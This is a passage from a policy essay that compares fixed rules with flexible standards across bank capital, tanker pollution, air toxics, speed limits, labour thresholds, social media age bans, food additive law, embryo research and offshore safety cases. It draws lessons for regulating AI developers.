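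Suppose a bank has one contract that gains £10 million if the two-year interest rate rises by a point, and another that loses £9 million if the three-year rate does. These rates usually move together, so a one-point rise would normally leave the bank £1 million better off. A rule that ignores this adds the two exposures and treats the bank as having £19 million at risk. The 2012 rule had much the same flaw and imposed enormous charges on portfolios that had never suffered a serious loss. Regulators worried that banks would stop using the clearing houses that make such trading safer.

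An even simpler rule would let all gains and losses cancel and put the exposure at £1 million. But if the two-year rate falls by a point while the three-year rate rises by a point, the bank loses the full £19 million. The first simple rule is therefore too strict and the second too lax. The regulators' replacement sorts contracts into three groups by length and allows only partial cancelling between groups. Noss and Murphy's example shows that simple rules are not always cautious, though their preferred rule is still short enough for regulators to set its numbers sensibly.

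The other main objection is that a leverage limit, like Basel I's broad categories, encourages banks to choose riskier assets, because these pay more and need no extra capital. The reversal among American banks is consistent with this. But Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena compared British banks that became subject to a leverage requirement with similar banks that did not, and found no shift into riskier assets. The British banks also had to meet risk-weighted requirements, which limited any such shift. The danger therefore seems greatest when the leverage ratio is the only rule, or the only one strict enough to constrain banks.

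### The leverage ratio in 2026

*Simplifying Basel III* (Casellina, Castrén and colleagues, 2026) shows how to work out which of the two rules is stricter for a given bank. Suppose the leverage ratio must be at least 3 per cent and the risk-weighted ratio at least 12 per cent, and that risky assets have an average weight of 50 per cent and safe assets a weight of zero. The risk-weighted rule then requires capital equal to 0.12 × 0.5, or 6 per cent, of the bank's risky assets. If risky assets make up more than half of the total, this is more than 3 per cent of all assets, so the risk-weighted rule is stricter. If they make up less than half, the leverage rule is stricter.

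Of 87 large banks in the European Union, 71 were closer to the risk-weighted limit than to the leverage limit at the end of 2024, so for most of them the leverage ratio serves as a backup. The data also suggest why a backup is useful. Casellina and colleagues found that every bank that combined very risky assets with very little capital had calculated its risk weights with its own models. Banks with riskier assets tended to hold more capital if they used the regulators' standard weights, but not if they used their own models. Banks differ in other ways that affect which method they use, so this does not prove that the models were at fault.

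The paper also questions whether regulators need every measure they have. Only about ten of the 87 banks were closer to the stable funding limit than to the limit set by another liquidity rule, which requires banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals. Modestly tightening the 30-day rule would make the stable funding ratio redundant. Buckmann and colleagues found that ratio useful, but they lacked the data to include the 30-day rule, so they could not test whether the ratio adds anything to it.

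In July, the Bank of England decided to keep the leverage ratio as protection against mistakes in risk weights (*Financial Stability in Focus*, 2026). British banks' average risk weights have been falling, partly because their lending has become safer. But banks have also expanded complex and opaque lending whose risks are hard to measure.

The British leverage rule has become less simple over time. In 2016 officials excluded banks' deposits at the central bank from total assets, and later raised the minimum ratio from 3 to 3.25 per cent to compensate. They also added two buffers, extra layers of capital above the minimum, and set each at 35 per cent of the matching buffer in the risk-weighted rules. In 2019 they decided to raise one of those risk-weighted buffers by a percentage point in normal times, and cut another risk-weighted requirement to offset the increase. They made no matching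 cut to the leverage requirement, so it rose unintentionally, by as much as a third of a percentage point for some banks.

The Bank of England now proposes to abolish the buffer that caused this, return the minimum to 3 per cent, and add a new buffer of 0.25 percentage points that officials could release in a crisis. Overall, the leverage ratio required of large banks would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. The remaining buffer for the most important banks would rise to half of its risk-weighted counterpart. American regulators made a similar change in late 2025, when they replaced a fixed 2 per cent leverage buffer for the largest banking groups with half of each group's risk-based surcharge. Both countries have tied part of the simple rule to the complicated rule it is supposed to back up.

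Supporters of looser rules want banks to lend and trade more. *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported in November that the Bank of England expected its wider reforms to release £175 billion of lending capacity. A few days later, *UK leverage ratio relief may not boost gilts intermediation* (Alexander, 2026) reported an industry panel's view that the market for British government bonds would also need other help.

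### What carries over to AI

The lesson about over-fitting applies well to AI, because regulators will probably have few serious accidents to learn from. A danger score that combined 20 test results, with weights estimated from a handful of incidents, could easily be as unreliable as the five-indicator model fitted to 100 banks. A few separate limits would probably make better use of so little evidence. Under such limits, a model that gave dangerous help with pathogens would fail even if its developer protected it well against theft.

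The bank tests support simple measures in general, but they don't show which ones to choose. Researchers could recommend the leverage ratio because they had compared it with other measures across dozens of bank failures, and even then the best indicator for small American banks was among the worst for large international ones. There is no similar record of disasters caused by AI developers, so we can't test in the same way whether training computation is a good measure.

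Most of these tests also measure prediction, and few banks outside North America had a legal reason to improve their leverage ratio in 2006. Like any proxy, the ratio may predict less well once the law gives banks that reason. But a leverage requirement keeps some of its value even when banks try to get round it, because the capital they have to hold absorbs losses whatever the cause. A limit on training computation provides no similar protection if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

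Haldane and Madouros also wanted supervisors to use judgement alongside simple rules. They recommended a smaller rulebook and fewer but much more experienced supervisors, because people learn good rules of thumb by living through events. Casellina and colleagues note that the Basel Committee, which writes the international accords, also stressed the need for supervisors' judgement after Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed in 2023. Haldane and Madouros worried that most supervisors had not worked through a full cycle of banking crises, which lasts 20 to 30 years, and AI regulators have far less experience than that.

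## Before-and-after studies: what happened when the type of rule changed

The bank tests mostly used figures from before the law gave banks a reason to change them. Researchers can see how people behave once a rule binds them by studying cases where lawmakers replaced one kind of rule with another. But other things change at the same time. If road deaths fall in the year after a new speed limit, the limit may be the cause, but so may safer cars or a snowy winter that kept people at home. The best studies therefore have a comparison group that lived through the same years without the legal change.

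### Oil tankers: limits on dumping and rules about tanks

An empty oil tanker needs weight to stay steady at sea. Until the 1950s, crews filled some of the oil tanks with seawater to provide that weight and washed out others with it. The water picked up oil left in the tanks, and captains pumped the mixture overboard before they reached port to load again. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) puts the loss at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average tanker's voyage. Together, tankers released a million tons or more this way each year, about twice as much as accidents did.

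MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, limits oil discharges in three ways. Within 50 miles of a coast, the water a ship releases must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the ship may release up to 60 litres of oil per mile. Over the voyage, it may release no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The treaty also requires equipment on large tankers. Segregated ballast tanks carry only seawater, so the ballast never touches oil, and crude oil washing systems clean the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 need one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 need segregated tanks, and newer ones need both.

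In theory, the discharge limits were the better rule. A tanker that can carry 100,000 tons has 400 tons of oil left clinging to its tanks, and the limits allow it to release less than 7 tons per voyage, so obeying them would keep more than 98 per cent of that oil out of the sea. The limits were also cheaper than the equipment rules, and oil companies supported them. Most shipping states opposed the equipment rules and accepted them largely to head off an American demand for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

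| | Discharge limits | Required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Where an inspector can see a breach | At sea while it happens, or in tanks that arrive suspiciously clean | In any port, and during construction |
| Chances to break the rule | Every voyage | Mainly when an owner orders or refits a ship |
| What a government can do | Prosecute, though for the 60-litre limit only the ship's home country can | Prosecute, or detain the ship |
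| Cost to the owner | Careful handling could save $17,000 of oil per voyage | Segregated tanks cost $5 million per ship and $1,500 per voyage |

A government can catch a captain who discharges more than 60 litres of oil a mile only if it has a plane or ship in the right place at the right time. An inspector in port can check on any day of a tanker's working life whether it has separate tanks. Detaining a tanker also hurts its owner immediately, because the ship earns nothing during the legal dispute.

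*Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) reports "dramatically higher levels of compliance" with the equipment rules. By 1991, more than nine in ten tankers had the equipment the treaty required for ships of their age. Compliance with the discharge limits is much harder to estimate, because most breaches leave no evidence. The comparison is strong because both rules covered the same countries in the same years, and both gave owners a large financial incentive to cheat. A general rise in environmental concern therefore can't easily explain why owners obeyed one rule and not the other.

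American power is a rival explanation. Mitchell (1993), in *Intentional Oil Pollution*, describes how leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which cared more about the problem and could put more pressure on other countries. This helps explain why shipping states accepted expensive equipment they didn't want, but it explains the gap in compliance less well, since the United States led while both rules were in force. But American pressure may have worked better on equipment because American inspectors could check it, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

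The sea probably became cleaner as a result. Official estimates of the oil released by tanker operations fell from about 1.1 million tonnes a year in the early 1970s to less than 0.2 million in 1989. These estimates depend partly on assumptions about how many crews followed the rules, and a slump in the oil trade in the early 1980s contributed to the fall. Still, the equipment probably helped, because ballast water that has never been in an oil tank has no oil in it to dump.

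MARPOL's discharge limits and equipment rules are both fixed rules, and the discharge limits contain more numbers. The case is therefore evidence for checkability, but it provides little evidence about whether rules work better than standards.

### Toxic air pollutants: from "safe" to "as clean as the best"

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set a limit for each that left "an ample margin of safety" for public health. Twenty years later, the agency had set limits for only seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, arsenic and radioactive substances.

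The wording was part of the problem, because scientists often assume that no dose of a cancer-causing chemical is completely safe. A literal reading could have required the EPA to close whole industries. Once the EPA listed a pollutant, it also faced a legal deadline for limiting it. An agency worried about closures and lawsuits could avoid both by not listing the pollutant. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had to decide what level was safe without considering cost, which made each decision even harder.

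Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act in 1990 and listed 189 pollutants itself. For each type of large industrial plant, the EPA now had to find out what the cleanest plants were already achieving. This was easier than its old task of first working out what exposure was safe. The limit for existing plants generally had to be at least as strict as the average for the cleanest 12 per cent.

Suppose 50 factories make the same product. The cleanest 12 per cent, six factories, release 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 grams of a pollutant for every kilogram they make. Their average is 2 grams, so the other 44 factories have to get down to 2 grams or less. The EPA needs data from the factories for this calculation, but it doesn't have to settle how many cancers a gram will cause. Owners also find it harder to say the limit is impossible when some competitors already meet it.

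By the mid-2000s the EPA had issued 96 of these standards, covering 174 types of industrial source. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had issued many of them late and had made much less progress with small sources. Even so, the agency had done far more in 15 years than in the previous 20. The EPA estimates that total emissions of toxic air pollutants fell by about two-thirds between 1990 and 2014.

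Technology-based limits were only one reason for the improvement. The 1990 law also chose the pollutants, set a timetable and required permit-writers to set limits plant by plant if the EPA fell too far behind. Public pressure had grown after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American companies also had to start publishing their toxic emissions in the late 1980s, which embarrassed some into cutting them. Part of the fall in emissions came from cleaner vehicles and fuels, which the standards for industrial plants don't cover. The evidence that the new law got limits issued is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much pollution those limits prevented.

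A technology-based limit also does not depend on who lives nearby, so a factory in the desert gets the same limit as one beside a school. Congress foresaw this and told the EPA to return to each industry within eight years and estimate the remaining risk. For many industries, the agency judged that risk acceptable, which usually meant that the most exposed neighbours faced an added lifetime cancer risk of no more than about 100 in a million.

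Ethylene oxide showed why the second look was necessary. Companies use this gas to sterilise medical equipment and make other chemicals. In 2016 the EPA concluded that it was dozens of times more potent as a cause of cancer than the agency had thought. Some plants that had complied with their technology-based limits for years turned out to be exposing their neighbours to cancer risks far above 100 in a million. Closer compliance checks could not have revealed this, because the limits were not based on risk. The EPA did not issue tighter limits for sterilisers and chemical plants until 2024. The 1990 law thus worked best by combining a rule that the agency could write quickly with a later judgement about whether that rule was good enough.

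### Montana: "reasonable and prudent"

Until December 1995, the federal government used highway money to make states keep their speed limits low. When Congress ended this policy, Montana returned to its older daytime rule for cars, which required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions. Numerical limits still applied at night.

In March 1996 a Montana highway patrol officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles an hour on a dry road in daylight. The officer thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with hills and curves, but did not say what speed would have been lawful. The state's lawyer couldn't give the Montana Supreme Court a figure either. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), four of the seven judges struck down the speed rule as too vague, because drivers could not tell what it required and each officer was free to decide what was too fast. The legislature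 then set a daytime limit of 75 on interstate highways from late May 1999. For the five months between the ruling and the new limit, Montana had no enforceable daytime speed rule for cars, although reckless driving was still a crime.

Opponents of speed limits have emphasized those five months. The National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, promoted an analysis that found unusually few deaths while there was no limit and more after it returned. The difference is less dramatic in yearly figures.

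| Year | Daytime rule for cars | Road deaths in Montana |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Numerical limit until December | 215 |
| 1996 | Reasonable and prudent | 200 |
| 1997 | Reasonable and prudent | 265 |
| 1998 | Reasonable and prudent until late December | 237 |
| 1999 | No enforceable speed rule, then 75 on interstates from late May | 220 |
| 2000 | 75 on interstates | 237 |
| 2001 | 75 on interstates | 230 |

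The worst and best years in the table both came under "reasonable and prudent". Deaths averaged 234 a year from 1996 to 1998 and almost exactly the same in 2000 and 2001. Chance would typically make a yearly total of that size vary by about 15 (roughly its square root), so a modest effect in either direction would be hard to see. The five months without a limit are even less informative because they ran from late December to late May and missed the summer, when more people drive.

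Another weakness of the comparison is that Montana had barely enforced its old daytime limit. For years the state had treated daytime speeding as a waste of fuel and fined drivers $5. Drivers who knew about the fine had less reason to change their behaviour when Montana dropped the limit in 1995. The limit it introduced in 1999 was also higher than the old one. A simple comparison of 1995 with 2000 therefore mixes a change in the type of rule with changes in strictness and enforcement.

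National data are better for studying the effect of stricter limits. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009), in *Long-Term Effects of Repealing the National Maximum Speed Limit in the United States*, estimated that the higher limits states adopted after 1995 increased road deaths by about 3 per cent overall and 9 per cent on rural interstates. This suggests that the number a state chooses matters, but it doesn't show whether a numerical limit is safer than a "reasonable and prudent" rule. Montana's experience is good evidence that a vague speed rule can fail in court, but it is too weak to support either side's claims about deaths.

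### France: stopping at 49 employees

In France, many labour rules apply once a firm reaches 50 employees. In the period economists have studied most, firms of that size had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with their staff and prepare a formal plan before large redundancies. Economists can use the threshold to measure how much a bright line changes what people do, although France did not replace one type of rule with another.

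The method relies on the number of firms normally falling smoothly as size increases. Suppose a smooth curve predicts 200 firms with 49 employees and 195 with 50, but the records show 400 and 150. The extra firms at 49 probably chose not to grow, or hid an employee, to avoid the duties that begin at 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50.

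They also found fewer firms above the threshold than they would expect from the pattern among smaller firms, which suggests that the duties continue to cost a firm money as it grows. From these two facts, they estimated that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. On their main assumptions, the total loss was 3.4 per cent of national income. Most of that loss arises because wages don't fall enough to offset the cost, so fewer people have jobs. The estimate is much lower if wages adjust freely. The calculation leaves out whatever workers gain from a safety committee or a works council, so it can't show whether the rules are worthwhile.

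Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu offer a rival explanation in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, arguing that many firms that report 49 employees actually have more. The bulge at 49 is large in tax records, where firms report their own headcount, and much smaller in payroll records that list each worker. Whether firms stay small or under-report matters a lot for the economic cost, because a firm that lies about its fiftieth employee has still hired that person. It matters less to the workers, who go without a safety committee in both cases.

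A firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid the duties that start at 50 is obeying the law, so a compliance rate would not reveal the problem. (AI developers can similarly train a model just below a computing threshold.) In 2019 France relaxed the rule so that many of the duties apply only after a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. This gives a growing firm less reason to stop at 49, but its workers may wait five years longer for protection.

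### Australia: a number wrapped around a standard

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect on 10 December 2025. The age is a fixed rule, like the age limit for airline pilots, but the platforms' duty to enforce it is a standard. They must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, and the law leaves them to choose the steps. It doesn't penalise children who have accounts, or their parents.

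This makes a breach hard to prove. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, explains that eSafety has to consider everything a platform has done, and that courts will ultimately decide what was reasonable. If an inspector finds a 14-year-old with an account, that is a reason to investigate but not proof that the platform broke the law. eSafety also published a list of ten services it believed the law covered, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, but only a court or a ministerial rule can settle which services are covered.

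Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by March. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, and many had several accounts, some of which they no longer used, so surveys give a better idea of how many children actually left.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed about 1,000 parents and children from before the ban until three months after it. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. An earlier eSafety survey of 898 parents had found a larger fall, from 49.7 to 31.3 per cent. The surveys covered different ages, but parents may also have lost track of what their children were doing. In the later survey, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3 to 33.3 per cent. A ban can make a problem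 harder for parents to see without making it smaller.

Outside researchers found even less change in how much teenagers used the platforms. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and about three months later. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using platforms the law covers. The main test compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over. The two groups should be almost identical except that the ban applies only to the younger one, so if the ban worked well, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. The researchers found no good evidence of a jump.

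That test could easily have missed a modest effect, because Barnes and colleagues planned their sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, which very few laws could produce in three months. They also found that daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, as the government wanted, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The ban might also affect 16-year-olds, who have less reason to open an app if their younger friends have left it. This would make the jump in use at 16 smaller even if the law was reducing use.

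Most children didn't need a clever trick to keep their accounts. In eSafety's survey, half of those who still had an account said the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2 per cent said it had estimated their age wrongly. Giving a false age was also common, at 37.1 per cent. In a survey of adolescents by Barnes and colleagues, 15 to 19 per cent had used a fake account and 6 to 11 per cent a private browser. FBC News reported that one platform had let users try its face-recognition check an average of 24 times a day, so a child could keep trying until the software made a mistake. The platform has since stopped this.

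The Age Verification Providers Association concluded in *BMJ publishes research confirming age assurance is not being deployed in Australia* that the ban had not yet had a proper test. Its members sell age checks and would profit from wider use, but the surveys support its claim that platforms made little use of them. That limited use is still a failure of the law as written, because the government left the choice of method to companies that lose users whenever a check works.

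There is also little sign yet that the ban has reduced harm. Most children told eSafety that their wellbeing had changed little or not at all, and 65.4 per cent thought the ban had had no effect on them. Some moved to services such as Pinterest, which the regulator doesn't consider covered. More encouragingly, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent. If children want accounts mainly because their friends have them, this could matter more in later years. But better enforcement might still not improve mental health much. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of the research have found only small links between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

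Enforcement has been slow. In March, eSafety was investigating five platforms and hoped to decide on some action by mid-year. In June, the government announced that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million and let the regulator demand more documents (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October, Australia was still preparing to sue (Hutchinson, *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*, 2026). The expected targets were Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

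### Britain's duty of care

Britain began with a broader approach in its Online Safety Act of 2023, which requires online services to assess the risks they pose to children and take proportionate measures against them. The regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes that describe suitable measures. The Act set no minimum age for social media accounts. Its duties to protect children took effect in July 2025.

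The British law's rule for sites that show pornography is much easier to check than the rest of the law. These sites must use "highly effective" age checks, so an inspector can visit one and see whether it asks for proof of age. Ofcom's early penalties concentrated on clear failures to meet requirements like this one. In December 2025, for example, it fined AVS Group, which runs pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate checks. It is far harder to bring a case that a platform has done too little about harmful videos that its software recommends to a 13-year-old.

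Users also found ways round the British checks. The number of people using virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, more than doubled in the weeks after the checks began, then partly fell back. Adults who didn't want to show identification may account for much of the increase, so we can't use it to estimate how many children got through.

Australia's law was meant to keep children off certain platforms, while Britain's was meant to make platforms safer for the children who used them. Because the laws had different aims and nobody has measured their results in the same way, the available evidence can't show which country has protected children better. It does suggest that the two approaches differ less than "simple ban" and "duty of care" imply. In both countries, regulators have struggled to prove that a large company's efforts were inadequate, but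 have had an easier time when they could point to a missing check.

Australia already had an age limit and Britain a duty of care, and each country is now copying the other. The British government announced in June 2026 that it would ban social media for under-16s. A minister promised to require "highly effective age assurance" instead of Australia's "reasonable steps", according to Central FM's *Worrying study shows Australia's social media ban has made no meaningful difference*. In November, Australia passed a Digital Duty of Care Act that resembles the British law, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's global revenue (details of the vote are in ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). Platforms will have to write a risk assessment every year, according to Smalley's *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (2026). Evidently,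 neither Australian legislators nor British ministers thought their existing rule was enough on its own.

### What made rules enforceable, and when that reduced harm

Enforcement worked best when breaking the rule left lasting evidence that officials could find. Inspectors in any port could check whether a tanker had separate tanks, whereas an oil slick drifted away from the ship that made it. Enforcement was also easier when people had few chances to break the rule. A shipowner chooses equipment once in many years, but a platform has to keep out millions of children every day, and each of them can try again the next day. It also helped if officials could act without first having to establish what was reasonable, as a port could by detaining a ship.

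A numerical limit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule to work. The discharge limits at sea were precise, but captains could ignore them. The Australian age limit is also precise, but the regulator has to prove something vaguer. The requirement for separate tanks, which depends on whether a ship has them, worked better than either.

Better enforcement most clearly reduced harm in the case of tankers, because the equipment inspectors checked for also kept oil out of the water. American air pollution law probably reduced harm too, but the case of ethylene oxide shows how much danger can remain even when every plant complies. In Montana, the return of a numerical speed limit made speeding easier to prosecute, but the deaths are too few and vary too much to show whether it saved lives. The French threshold may have left some workers with less protection than intended, though nobody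 counted the injuries. In Australia, enforcement has been too weak to show how a well-enforced age limit would affect children.

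## Case histories: fixed prohibitions and flexible safety regimes over decades

Most before-and-after studies follow a change in the law for only a few years. Over several decades, a law may fall behind the science, and the people it binds have time to learn its weak points, but nobody can rerun those decades under a different law. A single case history can refute a claim that something never happens and show step by step how a regime failed, but it can't show how often regimes fail that way.

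American law on food additives and British law on embryo research each contain a prohibition that has lasted for decades. Britain's offshore oil industry and England's builders have worked under rules that leave much more to judgement.

### The Delaney Clause

In the 1950s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed food to contain small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide that causes cancer. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, complained that this had opened a door to carcinogens that "should be slammed shut and locked". Congress put his wording, the Delaney Clause, into the Food Additives Amendment of 1958. The clause bars regulators from calling an additive safe once an appropriate test shows that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. This was reasonable given the science of the day. According to the later court ruling in *Les v. Reilly* (Environmental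 Law Reporter, 1992), scientists had told Congress they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen.

The Delaney Clause became stricter as chemists got better at finding traces, though Congress never voted for the change. In 1978, the law professor Merrill noted that the smallest detectable amount had been 50 parts per million in 1958, and that chemists could now detect parts per trillion. In a kilogram of food, the detectable amount had fallen from 50 milligrams to a few billionths of a gram. The law counts a substance as an additive if people can reasonably expect it to end up in food, so better instruments brought more packaging chemicals and residues under the clause.

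Officials, judges and Congress made exceptions to the Delaney clause's ban on carcinogenic additives. In 1979 a federal court told the FDA that it could disregard a negligible amount of a chemical that seeped from a plastic bottle into a drink. In 1982 the FDA decided that the clause did not cover a harmless dye that contained a trace of a carcinogen left over from manufacture. The FDA moved to ban saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats. Saccharin was then the only low-calorie sweetener on the American market, and dieters and diabetics protested. Congress suspended the ban and kept renewing the suspension.

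The longest fight was over pesticides. Another part of the law let farmers leave small residues on raw crops even if the pesticide caused cancer, and let the same concentration pass into processed food. But the Delaney Clause applied if processing made the residue more concentrated. Suppose the legal limit is one milligram of a pesticide per kilogram, and four kilograms of grapes carry four milligrams. The grapes dry into one kilogram of raisins that still carries four milligrams, four times the limit. The clause prohibited the residue on the raisins, even though eating all of them would expose a person to no more pesticide than eating all the grapes.

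A 1987 National Academies study, in its chapter *The Current System*, described how two separate laws interacted so that strictness about one danger could make food less safe. The study called this the Delaney paradox. A pesticide with a tiny cancer risk could be replaced by one with a larger risk of some other illness, or by a stronger carcinogen that did not concentrate in processed food.

The EPA, which regulates pesticides, tried to solve this in 1988 by reading an exception for negligible risks into the clause. It continued to allow four pesticides in processed food after listing them as carcinogens. In *Les v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the EPA could not make this exception. The judges knew that many experts thought the clause unwise, but said only Congress could change it. The EPA was slow to act on the ruling. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in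 1994 that the agency had proposed to end the uses named in the case but had not withdrawn its permission for the same pesticides on raw crops, though its own policy required it to.

In August 1996, Congress redefined pesticide residues so that they no longer count as additives. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that this did not repeal the Delaney Clause, although many people reported that it had. The act replaced the prohibition on these residues with one standard for raw and processed food, "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The EPA must consider children's diets and people's total exposure. A House committee still wanted a numerical limit, and said it expected the agency to allow an added lifetime cancer risk of no more than about one in a million. Farmers, food companies and environmental groups all supported the act.

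The old clause remains in force for other additives, and colourings have had a nearly identical one since 1960. In 1990 the FDA ended the use of the dye Red No. 3 in cosmetics and skin treatments because high doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but the dye stayed legal in sweets, cakes and swallowed medicines. *FDA moves to eliminate carcinogenic Red 3 from foods*, published by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes how the Center and 23 other organisations and scientists petitioned the FDA in 2022 to end these remaining uses.

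The FDA granted the petition in January 2025 and banned the dye "as a matter of law", even though it had concluded that the tumours come from a hormonal mechanism specific to rats and that the dye meets the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm (Federal Register, 2025). Rats showed no relevant effect at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, about 143 times the highest estimated human intake of 0.25. (The FDA gives the margin as 210, which doesn't match its own figures.) The agency refused to consult an advisory committee, saying that the finding about rats had not required scientific judgement. It also told the public that the available science did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk (FDA, 2025). Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to stop using the dye, and drug makers until January 2028.

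The Delaney Clause was adopted and eventually enforced against Red No. 3 in food, but if the FDA is right about the science, that ban protects hardly anyone. The 35-year delay also shows that regulators may fail to enforce a rule even when compliance is easy to check. The FDA had the decisive fact in 1990 but acted on food only after outsiders petitioned, and by then California had passed its own ban. The best argument for the clause is that it kept companies from trying to put some chemicals in food, because they knew what one bad animal test would mean, but nobody has measured how many. Congress has narrowed the clause but never repealed it, perhaps because opponents could easily describe repeal as a vote for carcinogens in food.

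### The fourteenth day

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that the law allow research on human embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form, appears at about that time. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so some people doubted that it was yet an individual. Three of the committee's 16 members opposed any research on embryos.

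A limit based on the streak alone would have been harder to check, because embryos develop at different speeds and somebody has to look for the streak and recognise it. Warnock preferred a number because "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records", as quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. The day is a proxy for a stage of development, and the 1990 law uses both. Scientists must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses the research. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) notes that the count starts when the process of creating the embryo begins, so an inspector mostly needs a dated record.

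The 14-day limit probably also saved embryo research in Britain. In 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have stopped nearly all of it, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow research within the limit. A fixed day let hesitant members permit some research without seeming to permit everything. A rule allowing any research that a committee considered reasonable would probably have reassured them less.

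Devaney (2025), in *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, calls the rule remarkable for having stood the test of time, but for most of that time nobody was able to break it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor points out that when the limit was new, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a few days. Like the early whaling quotas, it hardly restricted the people it bound. It began to matter in 2016, when two research teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped to stay within it. Even now, few laboratories do this work and every British one needs a licence, so the rule is much easier to police than a limit on something that thousands of firms do.

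Scientists began asking for a later limit once the old one restricted their research. They want to study the weeks when organs start to form, which might help explain miscarriages and congenital conditions. In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the limit to 28 days (BioNews, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, recommended 30 days after a review that lasted more than a year and included a citizens' summit of 110 people. Smajdor objects that the benefits are speculative and that the public hears about them from scientists who stand to gain. She suggests that the rule may never have been a moral constraint, only a symbol of what the public would accept. The limit in British law is still 14 days.

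Both recommendations would replace one fixed day limit with another. The International Society for Stem Cell Research took a more flexible approach in 2021, when it removed growing human embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden work and suggested specialist review in countries where the law and the public allow it. It may have been able to drop the fixed limit because, as a professional society, it doesn't have to win a vote in Parliament.

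The rule is also becoming a worse fit for its purpose. Since 2023 scientists have used stem cells to build structures that resemble embryos of about 14 days, without an egg or sperm. British law does not treat these structures as embryos, so the limit does not cover them, however closely they come to resemble embryos.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. Gas pipelines connected to other platforms then burst and fed the fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought the existing rules relied too much on detailed instructions and gave companies too little reason to examine how a whole platform could fail. After his 1990 report, the government required every operator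 to write a safety case and have the regulator accept it.

A safety case connects a claim to evidence through an argument, a structure that the British military's manual, MAA's *MASSC*, also teaches. An operator might claim that a gas leak is very unlikely to kill anyone in the living quarters. It could argue that leaks are rare, that an automatic valve will cut off the gas, and that escaped gas seldom ignites, and use maintenance records and test results as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious leak happens once in 100 years, the valve fails one time in 20, and the gas ignites one time in ten. The yearly chance of a fire that the valve fails to stop is then

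**1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000**

The multiplication is valid only if these failures are independent. If the electrical fault that disables the valve also makes the spark, every valve failure during a leak causes a fire, and the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. The connection isn't visible in the arithmetic, so someone has to know the platform well enough to notice it.

The operator must also show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. It must revise the case when the platform changes. Britain's Ministry of Defence describes safety cases as best practice partly because they centre on assessing risk. Researchers have since proposed them for AI.

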